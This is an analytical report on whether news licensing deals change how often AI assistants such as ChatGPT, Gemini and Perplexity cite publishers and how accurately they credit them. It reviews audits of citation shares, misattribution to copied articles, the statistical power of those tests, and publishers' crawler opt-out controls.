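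The study also covers little ordinary news. Dated news articles made up only 5.1% of licensed publishers' citations, while "best of" lists and similar rankings made up 38.1%, buying guides and money advice 15.1%, and product reviews 5.6%. The most-cited pages included TechRadar's software reviews and Forbes Advisor's insurance guides. OtterlyAI sorted pages by their web addresses, which probably misses news articles without a date in the address, but news would still be a minority of citations even if its share were several times higher. A citation advantage for insurance guides may not apply to news questions, such as one about lead in school water.

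Even the commercial figures may be out of date. In *ChatGPT's research depth doubled*, Searchable, another company that tracks brands in AI answers, reports an overnight change on 8 August 2026. The number of pages ChatGPT showed it had consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer, and product review sites lost citations.

A deal could also affect how often people click on a citation. Abu-Fadel mentions separate data from TollBit, analysed by Press Gazette, in which ChatGPT links to publishers with OpenAI deals had about seven times the click-through rate of links to other publishers. The more prominent links described in OpenAI's 2024 pitch deck could explain the difference, but people may also prefer to click on publishers they know.

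### Who gets cited for news?

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put news questions to ChatGPT and published the results in *Revealed* (January 2026). The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of the answers, more than any other outlet. Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times came next. The BBC, the most popular news source in the UK, did not appear in any of them.

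*AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that researchers put 100 queries about UK news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in October and November 2025. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries, so they may not resemble what people in Britain ask.

ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers, and Gemini did so in 53%. With 100 queries, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance, so the ChatGPT figure is not strong evidence that the deal increased citations. The Guardian also made up a larger share of Gemini's links to publishers (37%) than of ChatGPT's (27%).

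Gemini's result would weaken the licensing explanation less if Google had been paying the Guardian too, but it is unclear whether it was. Google's December 2025 agreements with publishers came after IPPR ran its queries, though they may have built on earlier partnerships. Without evidence that Google was paying for the Guardian's use in Gemini that autumn, the safer reading is that an assistant can rely heavily on the Guardian without a licence.

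The Guardian was the top source on the two products that didn't use the BBC, and the BBC's absence probably explains much of that. The BBC was the top source on the two products that did use it, and the Guardian is an obvious substitute because it is also large and has no paywall. Google runs both Gemini and AI Overviews, but Gemini never cited the BBC, while AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of answers. The BBC could keep its articles out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but at the time it couldn't do the same for AI Overviews.

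A licensing deal does not guarantee citations either. The Sun appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers, although its owner, News Corp, has one of the largest known deals with OpenAI.

In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources relevant to the question" and that OpenAI respects the choice of publishers such as the BBC to stay out. The spokesperson also called OpenAI the only major AI company to have partnerships with leading UK publishers, but didn't say in the quoted remarks whether those partners get priority.

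Evidence from Germany fits the licensing explanation better. The think tank Agora asked five assistants for the latest developments on subjects such as migration, climate and domestic politics. Fink & Fuchs' *The New Gatekeepers*, a summary by a communications agency, reports that ChatGPT cited Welt.de more often than the other nine sites in its top ten combined. Welt belongs to Axel Springer, one of OpenAI's first partners, and Agora's researchers suggest that the partnership may be one reason ChatGPT cited it so often. Among the other assistants, AI Overviews and Perplexity most often cited the public broadcaster's site Tagesschau.de, Claude cited ZDFheute and Gemini cited Deutschlandfunk. This evidence is more relevant than the 48% figure because the questions were about news and the other assistants most often cited other sites, but it concerns only one publisher.

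In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared answers from ChatGPT's website with answers from its API, the interface that software developers use. They collected more than 24,000 answers to German-language news questions over five weeks. The Decoder reports that Welt and Bild, another Axel Springer title, made up about 13% of references on the website and 2% in the API. The gap suggests that licensing increases citations, because a licence for display in ChatGPT might well affect only the website.

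But the website favoured established outlets in general. Germany's public broadcasters supplied 34.6% of the website's sources and 12.2% of the API's, so their share was 2.8 times as high on the website. The Axel Springer titles' share was 6.5 times as high. That ratio is about 2.3 times the public broadcasters', so Axel Springer still had an extra advantage on this comparison. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found a similar shift. ChatGPT's website mostly used editorial and review sources, while the API leaned towards manufacturers and brands. Some of the difference between the website and the API is therefore unrelated to news licences.

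### Size and concentration

Assistants send a large share of their news citations to a few outlets. In IPPR's test, an average of 34% of each product's links to journalism went to a single news brand. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used these results to calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. Citations in all four AI products were far more concentrated than news use through any online route in the UK in 2017, including going directly to news sites. Nielsen warns that the two datasets are not directly comparable, since the 2017 figures mostly come from tracking real users.

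Deals can't be the main reason for this concentration, because the BBC received 31% of Perplexity's links to publishers a few months after threatening to sue the company. Concentration also isn't universal. The University of Zurich's media research centre, fög (2025), found fairly high diversity among the Swiss outlets that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited.

Audience size partly explains which outlets AI systems cite. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compared citations from five AI systems with web traffic to news sites in 76 countries. Outlets with more visitors tended to get more citations, with a typical correlation of 0.51 between the two rankings. If popularity were the only thing linking the systems' choices, the rankings of any two systems should correlate at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), but the actual correlation was 0.65.

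The assistants share preferences that traffic doesn't explain. These could reflect open access, clear writing or good positions in search results, but one company's contracts are unlikely to produce a preference that its competitors share. Citations were more concentrated than traffic on all five systems. The typical ratio was 1.35 for ChatGPT, 1.57 for AI Overviews and 2.08 for Gemini. These figures aren't evidence that OpenAI's deals have made ChatGPT unusually narrow. The prompts were in English and leaned towards American questions.

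In Yang's data from early 2025, however, several of OpenAI's partners were among the news sites its models cited most. AP received 12.2% of the models' news citations and the Financial Times 7.0%. AP received only 0.9% of Perplexity's news citations, and the Financial Times wasn't in Perplexity's top 20. OpenAI's models also concentrated their citations on fewer sites. Their top 20 news sites received 67.3% of their news citations, compared with 31.9% for Google's top 20 and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

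Reuters, however, ranked first, with 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and 1.5% of those from Perplexity's. Poynter had counted Reuters among the newsrooms without an OpenAI deal. OpenAI's models cited Reuters at about 15 times Perplexity's rate, and AP at about 14 times. If Reuters had such an advantage without a licence, AP might have had one without its licence too. Reuters did have a deal with Microsoft, whose search engine supplied results to ChatGPT, so a licence could have helped it indirectly. Even so, assistants can differ this much in how often they cite a publisher that has no contract with the assistant's maker.

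### Search, blocked competitors and familiar names

A licensed publisher may be cited often simply because it does well in the search that precedes the answer. Chen and Koudas found that how often and how high ChatGPT's search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website. The page's own properties, such as its length and how well its title matched the questions, explained 2.8%. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results, though about half of the missing pages came from websites that did appear there.

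News seems to work differently from the commercial questions in that study. Resoneo (2026), a search consultancy, estimated from the length of ChatGPT's text extracts that 46.1% of its news results came from Google and 52.6% from OpenAI's own index. For product questions, 97.6% came from OpenAI's index. A newspaper that ranks well in Google can therefore probably appear in ChatGPT's news answers through Google's results as well as OpenAI's index, whether or not it has a licensing deal.

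If OpenAI does favour its partners, it wouldn't need to put them first, because getting them into the results at all could provide most of the benefit. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that pages below 15th place still had citation rates of 24.0% and 19.0% in two recent versions of ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas found a much lower rate of 3.5% for places 11 to 20, perhaps because they used a small model through the API. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* that the API and ChatGPT cited the same website more often than the same page.

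The little direct evidence on OpenAI's search index suggests that licensed publishers get no special treatment. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that data from July 2026 showed no difference in how the index served licensed and unlicensed sites. Pages served in the same way could still be ranked differently. In October, *OpenAI-Partnerpipeline* (ctsd, 2026), from a German IT company, described a separate channel that supplies ChatGPT with ready-made summaries of partners' articles, but it relied on unnamed reports. If the channel exists, it would be a clear way for a contract to change answers.

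Blocking by competitors could raise licensed publishers' citation premium on ChatGPT even if its search didn't favor licensed pages. Suppose half of all unlicensed news pages come from famous publishers and get 15 citations each, while the other half come from obscure ones and get 5. The unlicensed average is 10. If licensed publishers are also famous and get 15 citations per page, their premium is 50%. Now suppose the famous unlicensed publishers all block OpenAI. Only the obscure unlicensed pages remain available to ChatGPT, so the unlicensed average there falls to 5 and the licensed publishers' premium rises to 200%, even though their pages get no more citations than before. On other assistants, the premium stays at 50%. Comparing ChatGPT with other assistants, as in the 2.12 / 1.45 calculation, would then make the effect of blocking look like the effect of a deal.

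Licensing probably affects which publishers AI models cite. In Yang's data, the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, was among the 20 news sites that Perplexity cited most, but it was not in the top 20 for OpenAI's models. The BBC's share of citations was four times as high on Perplexity as on OpenAI's models.

ChatGPT also favours websites that its model already knows. Chen and Koudas asked the model, without letting it search, which websites it would recommend for each question. When those sites came up in a search, their odds of being cited were 1.6 times those of other sites at the same rank. ChatGPT may now be relying more on this knowledge. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, points to data from the tracking company Promptwatch on searches restricted to one named website. According to Searchable, the share of ChatGPT's queries that did this rose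 from 0.2% to 18% in the August change. The model has to choose the site for such a query before it sees any results, so it is unlikely to choose the *Courier*.

Familiarity, rather than licensing, may explain some citations of licensed publishers, since a model would have learned about AP and the Financial Times without a contract. But a licence could also increase familiarity. Many of OpenAI's deals let it train on a publisher's archive, which could make the model more likely to search for that publisher later. A lesser-known publisher might gain more from this than a famous one.

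### A test around signing dates

All of these studies look at publishers after they have signed. Following the same publishers from before the deal until well after it would much better separate the deal's effect from the effects of a newspaper's fame and size, which hardly change in the month it signs.

Researchers would put a fixed set of news questions to several assistants every day, starting months before a deal. They would record the signing publisher's share of citations and the share of similar publishers without a deal. They would then compare the changes. Suppose they found these averages:

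| Share of news citations | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing publisher, on ChatGPT | 4% | 9% | × 2.25 |
| Similar unlicensed publishers, on ChatGPT | 8% | 12% | × 1.5 |
| Signing publisher, on other assistants | 5% | 6% | × 1.2 |
| Similar unlicensed publishers, on other assistants | 10% | 10% | × 1 |

After the deal, the publisher's share of citations on ChatGPT grew by a factor of 2.25. Similar publishers' shares grew there by a factor of 1.5, perhaps because ChatGPT had changed its search. Dividing 2.25 by 1.5 removes this shared growth and leaves 1.5. The signing publisher also outgrew similar publishers on other assistants by a factor of 1.2, perhaps because it had broken a big story. Dividing by 1.2 to remove that gives an estimated deal effect of 1.25, a 25% increase, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 125%.

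Comparing against unlicensed publishers is essential because citations change quickly. When Chen and Koudas compared two-week periods ten weeks apart, only 14% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website was common to both. Researchers would also have to check that the signing publisher wasn't already gaining on the others before the deal.

Even this design would need a further comparison to separate the effect of access from any preference ChatGPT gives partners. A publisher that had blocked OpenAI would normally unblock it when the contract began, and its citations would rise even if ChatGPT gave partners no priority. Comparing it with publishers that unblocked OpenAI without a deal would show how much of the rise came from access alone. Timing could help distinguish a change in search from the model's familiarity with a publisher through training. A jump within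 days of a new feed going live would suggest search, while one that came only with the next model would suggest training. The researchers would need to know when OpenAI began using the content, which may be weeks after the deal was announced.

No study of licensing deals appears to have used this design yet. The closest is *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), a study of Google's opt-out that compares how citation rates changed after 31 August for websites that did and did not block certain AI crawlers. It also shows why the earlier trend matters. Across all types of website, citation rates for those that blocked Google's AI-training crawler had already risen by 0.6 percentage points relative to the others before that date, though this was only marginally significant.

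OpenAI's recent deals offer good opportunities to test whether licensing increases citations. According to the marketing firm Foundation Inc, OpenAI added Brazil's Grupo Folha and Grupo UOL in May 2026, followed by India's Bennett, Coleman & Co. and Indian Express Group in September. Both countries have large competing newspapers for comparison, and one set of deals came before ChatGPT's August change and the other after it. Companies that sell AI monitoring may already have suitable daily data. Expiring contracts would allow the same test in reverse. If a publisher kept its site open to OpenAI but lost its citations soon after its deal ended, fame could not easily explain the loss.

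## Are licensed publishers credited and summarised more accurately?

No test has shown that assistants credit or summarise licensed publishers more accurately than other publishers. The tests that included both licensed and unlicensed publishers were too small to detect a moderate difference, and later, larger tests did not compare the two groups. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that ChatGPT cited licensed publishers more often, but this doesn't show that it cited them more accurately, because ChatGPT can cite a page for a claim that isn't on it.

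### The Tow Center's two tests

In November 2024, soon after ChatGPT search launched, researchers at the Tow Center asked it to identify the sources of 200 quotations from news articles. The quotations came from ten articles at each of 20 publishers, and pasting any of them into Google or Bing would have brought up the right article in the first three results. *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) reports that ChatGPT got 153 of the 200 partly or completely wrong and expressed doubt in only seven answers. Forty of the quotations came from publishers that blocked its search crawler, so at least 113 of the wrong answers involved publishers that did not.

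The New York Post and The Atlantic had licensing deals with OpenAI and allowed all its crawlers, yet ChatGPT often cited their articles inaccurately. It also attributed a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel, which was suing OpenAI, to an article in Time, which had a deal. Counting citations alone would make this error look like a success for a licensed publisher.

OpenAI called the study "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data. The first objection is reasonable, since few people ask a chatbot to identify a quotation. The test measures whether an assistant can trace words to their source, and an assistant that does this badly might still summarise an article well after finding it.

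The researchers repeated the exercise in February 2025 with eight AI search tools, again using ten excerpts from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. CJR reported in March that more than 60% of the answers were wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. An answer that named the right newspaper could still count as partly incorrect if its link was bad.

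A tool could also lower its error rate by declining to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. ChatGPT never declined, and it got 134 of 200 answers wrong and expressed doubt 15 times. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones. Publishers would probably prefer a refusal to a false attribution, so the share of correct answers alone is a poor measure of how well a tool serves them.

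The results for individual publishers did not follow their deals:

| Publisher | Relationship with the AI company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deals with OpenAI and Perplexity | Among the most accurately identified, but no perfect score on either company's tools |
| San Francisco Chronicle | Covered by its owner Hearst's deal with OpenAI | ChatGPT identified one excerpt of ten, without a link |
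| Texas Tribune | Partner of Perplexity | Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of ten excerpts; the free version cited an unofficial copy for one |
| National Geographic | No deal with Perplexity, and blocked its crawlers | Perplexity's free version identified all ten |
| USA Today | Blocked ChatGPT's crawler | ChatGPT cited a copy of one article on Yahoo News |

Perplexity got a perfect score on National Geographic without permission to crawl it, while ChatGPT failed almost completely on the Chronicle, which it had permission to use. Perplexity Pro also identified almost a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it. It may have ignored robots.txt or found the same text on other sites. Google's Gemini gave only one completely correct answer in the whole test, even though 10 of the 20 publishers allowed its crawler.

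These cases show that a deal doesn't guarantee accurate credit, but they are weaker evidence on whether a deal helps. Hearst declined to comment, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was already receiving the Chronicle's articles through a feed in February 2025. If it wasn't, the test measured the effect of a contract that had been signed but not yet technically implemented.

### Why the copy gets the credit

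ChatGPT's worst misattribution in the first test was crediting a New York Times investigation into an endangered whale species to DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the whole article. The Times blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but publishers that allowed them also lost credit to copies. MIT Technology Review allowed the crawler, and ChatGPT still credited one of its articles to Government Technology, which had republished it under a syndication agreement.

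An original article and its copy match a quotation or question equally well, so the assistant's choice between them depends on other factors, such as which page is in its search index, which ranks higher and which it can read in full. Yahoo's copy of a *Millbrook Courier* article may have the advantage on all three if the *Courier* has a paywall, blocks crawlers or is less prominent in search.

In a Canadian study, paywalls had much more influence on which outlet could be credited than on whether AI assistants could report the story. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 articles published that February. The assistants' answers covered the substance of paywalled articles 64% of the time and of free articles 70% of the time. When an article was paywalled, the assistants had usually found the same story at a free outlet, though they sometimes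 cited the paywalled page directly.

If the *Courier* signs a deal and sends OpenAI every article through a feed, ChatGPT gets the original, but Yahoo's copy stays on the web. To link to the *Courier*, ChatGPT has to identify the two pages as the same article and then prefer the *Courier*'s version. Software can match copies fairly well if nobody has reworded them, and the feed could label the original. But OpenAI would still have to build in the preference, and no publisher has announced a contract that requires it.

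The feed and the search may also be separate systems. If an assistant gets some of its results from an outside search engine, that engine ranks Yahoo's page without taking into account the *Courier*'s deal with the assistant's maker. Something like this may explain why Perplexity cited copies of Texas Tribune articles despite the partnership.

The *Courier* might fix more of the problem through its contract with Yahoo than through its contract with OpenAI. It could require Yahoo to keep AI crawlers away from the copies, or to delay them for a day. It would probably have to accept less money in return, and the contract would not bind anyone who plagiarises its articles.

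A link to an authorised copy is usually a minor fault for the reader, because the text is the same. It matters more when the *Courier* corrects its story and Yahoo doesn't update the copy. An assistant that uses the copy instead of the corrected feed then credits the wrong outlet and gives the wrong number of contaminated schools.

### Why ten excerpts per publisher are too few

Chance could easily have produced the San Francisco Chronicle's low score. ChatGPT avoided error on 66 of its 200 queries, or 33%. If that were its true success rate for the Chronicle, it would get no more than one out of ten right about 11% of the time. If ChatGPT treated all 20 publishers identically, about two would be expected to score that badly. The 33% includes publishers that blocked ChatGPT, so the rate for publishers that allowed access may be higher. At 40%, the chance of such a low score falls to about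 5%, or roughly one publisher in 20.

To find out whether licensing helps, researchers would have to compare a group of licensed publishers with an unlicensed group. Suppose an assistant correctly identifies a share p₁ of unlicensed excerpts and p₂ of licensed ones. The number of queries needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of detecting a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 queries per group.

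That assumes every query is independent. Ten excerpts from one newspaper share a website, a paywall and a set of crawler rules, so an assistant will tend to succeed or fail on them together. If m is the number of excerpts per publisher and ρ is the correlation between results from the same publisher, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten excerpts and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the requirement rises to about 730 queries per group. The requirement depends even more on how large an effect the researchers hope to find:

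| Success rates to tell apart | Independent queries per group | Queries per group with a correlation of 0.1 | Publishers per group, at ten excerpts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 | 180 | 18 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 730 | 73 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,530 | 2,910 | 291 |

The Tow Center study covered only 20 publishers, licensed and unlicensed combined. Its 1,600 queries don't make up for that, because a deal with OpenAI should affect ChatGPT's answers but not Grok's, so each company's tools have to be compared separately. Only a very large effect would have shown up clearly, such as chatbots getting nearly every excerpt from licensed publishers right and half of the others wrong. The results are evidence against an effect that large.

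Using more excerpts from the same publishers would help only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, a test for a ten-point difference needs about 39 publishers per group, even with thousands of excerpts from each. OpenAI had signed only 17 news deals by the end of February 2025. Many of them cover several titles, but newspapers with the same owner often share a website design and a paywall, so each adds less information than an independent publisher would. The real correlation could also be higher than 0.1, and Perplexity's ten out of ten for National Geographic is weak evidence that it is. A test that compared the same publishers before and after they signed would need fewer publishers.

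Variation in an assistant's answers to the same question also adds noise. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT twice about the same Washington Post quotation, it first credited the New York Times, with the wrong date and no link, and then got everything right. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that Google's AI Overviews are also less consistent than ordinary Google results when someone repeats a query. The February 2025 test ran each excerpt only once on each tool. Repeating the queries would have averaged out some of this randomness, but it would not have made ten articles more representative of a newspaper.

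### The EBU and BBC study

The Tow Center tested whether assistants could find the source of a quotation. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a larger study it conducted with the BBC. The study examined how assistants use news when they answer ordinary questions.

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Their journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and counted an accuracy problem as significant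 if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Significant problem | Share of 2,709 answers |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

The sourcing figure depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together. Gemini often attributed claims to a broadcaster but linked to a different source or gave no link. The EBU suggests that the instruction to use a broadcaster's sources may have caused this, in which case Gemini's sourcing might have been better with an ordinary question. The accuracy figure is more representative, because all four assistants fell between 18% and 22%.

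Fifteen percent of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. Perplexity, for example, rewrote a union leader's words about "savage pay cuts" in Birmingham but kept the quotation marks.

Some of the unfaithful answers contained only correct numbers. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 disasters, had enough information to study 29 in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. ChatGPT's answer therefore implied a share of 11%, while the source's figures give 86% of the events studied.

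Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies, but they lifted their blocks while they collected the answers. This gave the assistants permission to read the articles, which is one of the main things a licence provides. Permission alone evidently doesn't make answers reliable, since 45% of them still had a significant problem.

This isn't quite a test of licensing, though, because the broadcasters opened their sites only temporarily, which may not have given crawlers time to build a full index. The broadcasters had also surveyed one another to make sure they had all published articles relevant to the questions, yet ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes answered that a broadcaster had nothing on a subject. A permanent feed might have prevented some of those failures, but would probably have helped less with the VRT answer, where ChatGPT had the right source and misreported it.

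### The BBC's improvement without a licence

The BBC had run a similar test of the same four assistants in December 2024, so it could compare its own results over six months. It found significant problems in 51% of 362 answers in the first test and 37% of 237 in the second. If the answers were independent, the true fall was probably between 6 and 22 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. The share of answers with significant accuracy errors fell less, from 31% to 25%, and chance alone could explain that change.

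Two changes in method make the improvement between rounds harder to measure. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the free versions were worse, the products improved by more than the figures show. But the second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, and that would make the improvement look larger than it was.

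Licensing is unlikely to explain the results, because the BBC had announced no licensing deal with any of the four companies. Access is also unlikely to explain them if the BBC opened its site for both rounds, which seems probable because the rounds used broadly similar methods. Changes to the products fit the results better. ChatGPT used the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, and its accuracy didn't improve. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%.

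A fall in errors after a publisher signs a deal does not prove that the deal caused it. Gemini's errors fell by almost half between the BBC's two tests, apparently without a contract between the BBC and Google. A newspaper that had signed with Google in January 2025 and run the same tests might have seen a similar fall and credited the contract.

### Faithfulness in 2026

The older figures are still cited. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quoted the study's 45% figure in July 2026, although OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's free users from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 before the study came out.

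The newer models do much better on factual questions. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, four of the six chatbots got more than 90% of the questions about BBC reports right. The researchers also recorded how often each chatbot linked to the BBC, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an article about the same test, gives the results:

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with a BBC link |
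|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0.0% |

Claude got nine out of ten questions right without linking to the organisation whose articles supplied the questions, presumably because other outlets had reported most of the same facts. Grok linked to the BBC far more than the others, though it had no publicly known deal, and was no more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash. An assistant can therefore be accurate about widely reported news without having a licence from the original publisher or crediting it. This would be less true of the *Courier*'s lead investigation, because there might be no other report of it.

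Grok 3 got 94% of the Tow Center's queries wrong in February 2025, and a year later Grok 4 got 95% of the multiple-choice questions right. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because choosing among five answers is much easier than producing a headline, a date and a working link. Even with search turned off, models chose the right answer 51 to 61% of the time. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini is a fairer measure of how much the model affects accuracy, because both answered the same questions. However, GPT-4o mini was a small model even when it was new.

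High scores also depend on accurate questions. Suzgun and colleagues changed some questions to assume something false, as a parent might by asking why the county had closed 14 schools when it had closed none. Models that had scored 88 to 96% on accurate questions scored between 19 and 70% on these. The model that accepted the false details most often did so 64% of the time. Licensed access to the *Courier*'s article would help only if the assistant compared the question with the article and corrected the parent.

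Longer answers give an assistant more chances to make a mistake. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers on elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This doesn't contradict the scores above 90%, because an answer with a dozen claims counts as wrong if one of them is wrong.

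Error rates for AI answers depend on whether a study counts individual claims or whole answers. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 89% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews. But the average Overview made about 13 claims, and only 42% of Overviews had support for all of them. The error rate is therefore 11% by claim and 58% by answer. The EBU's 45% is a share of answers, so comparing it with the 11% would misleadingly suggest a huge improvement.

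Fewer than 3% of the faulty Overviews had support for less than half of their claims. Support was better than average for health (95%) and politics (94%), but only 48% for the climate category, which consisted largely of weather queries. The researchers attribute the low figure to their method, since weather pages often changed after Google wrote the Overview and before the researchers checked it.

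A comparison of licensed and unlicensed news would run into the same problem whenever a newspaper updated a story. Paywalls could distort the comparison further. Xu and colleagues could not read text behind paywalls, so they may have marked claims as unsupported when the evidence was there. If a licence lets an assistant read the full article, a checker without a subscription could conclude that sentences based on the paywalled text were made up, and licensing would appear to make answers less faithful.

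### Credit as a design choice

Canada offers a useful baseline for credit without licences, because no Canadian news organisation had a deal comparable to the American and British ones when Bridgman and Owen ran their test. With search on, 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The rates ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for sources directly, naming rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. (Claude was also the main tool they used to help run the study.)

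Changing the question increased how often assistants named publishers by more than any plausible effect of a licensing deal. AI companies could presumably get a similar result, for licensed and unlicensed publishers alike, by changing their assistants' standing instructions. A contract could require this change, but a company could also make it without one. Either way, the change would not solve the problem of copies.

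Newer benchmarks don't necessarily measure that problem. *NewsBench* (October 2026) scores the sources in AI news answers by type, such as journalistic, scholarly or commercial, and by whether a state controls the outlet. The *Courier*'s original and a copy republished by another news outlet would probably get the same score, so an assistant could improve its score without crediting the newspaper that reported the story. The benchmark excludes answers without sources from this score instead of giving them a zero, and it does not yet deduct points for invented sources.

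The February 2025 test appears to be the latest public one to compare how accurately assistants credit licensed and unlicensed publishers. A new test would need many more publishers, repeated queries, and separate scores for finding the original article, naming it and reporting its content correctly. It would also need the full text of each article as it stood when the assistant answered, including any paywalled text. Outside researchers often can't get this text without the publisher's help.

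## What happens to answers when publishers opt out?

A publisher that opts out can stop an AI company from using its pages, but it can't withdraw the facts it has reported. The assistant will usually look for another account of the same story. How the answer changes depends on what other outlets have published and which opt-out control the publisher chooses, since most controls apply to only some uses of its pages.

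### What each control stops

OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's request calls for it. In late 2023 the Guardian, CNN, the New York Times and MailOnline blocked GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, while the BBC blocked both, according to the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT's responses change*. If a newspaper blocks only GPTBot, OpenAI can't use that program to collect its pages for training future models, but ChatGPT can still read them when someone asks about the news.

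The table shows what the main controls do when AI companies respect them.

| Control | What stops | What continues | Effect on ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking GPTBot | Collection of pages for OpenAI's training | ChatGPT search and visits at a user's request | None |
| Blocking OAI-SearchBot | Use of the site in ChatGPT's search answers | Training, unless the site also blocks GPTBot | None on Google, but fewer links from ChatGPT |
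| Google-Extended | Training of Google's AI models; grounding in the Gemini app | AI Overviews and AI Mode | None |
| Search generative AI control | Grounding and links in Google's AI search features | Training and the Gemini app | None intended |
| Paywall | Access to the full text for crawlers without permission | Headlines, opening lines and free coverage elsewhere | Small if the search crawler gets the full text |
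| Network-level block | Requests from crawlers that the network recognises | Visits by disguised crawlers | None, unless it also stops the search crawler |
| RSL licence terms | Nothing without the crawler's cooperation | Everything, if the crawler's operator ignores the terms | None |

None of these controls removes what a model has already learned, and none reaches copies on other sites.

Sites can list Google-Extended in robots.txt to limit how Google uses pages that its search crawler, Googlebot, has collected. This one setting covers both training and the Gemini app, so a publisher can't refuse training and stay in Gemini's answers. Publishers asked the CMA to make Google separate the two. Google objected that publishers would then take traffic from Gemini while withholding the training material that makes it possible. The CMA did not require the change, according to *Publisher Conduct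 Requirement* (2026), which explains the CMA's order.

Until this summer, a newspaper that wanted to leave AI Overviews had to limit its snippets in ordinary search results or leave Google Search altogether, because Google-Extended has never kept sites out of AI Overviews. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* that Google released its Search generative AI control worldwide on 31 August. Sites are included by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. 9to5Google notes that the control doesn't apply to the Gemini app, so a publisher that wants to leave all of Google's AI answers also needs Google-Extended.

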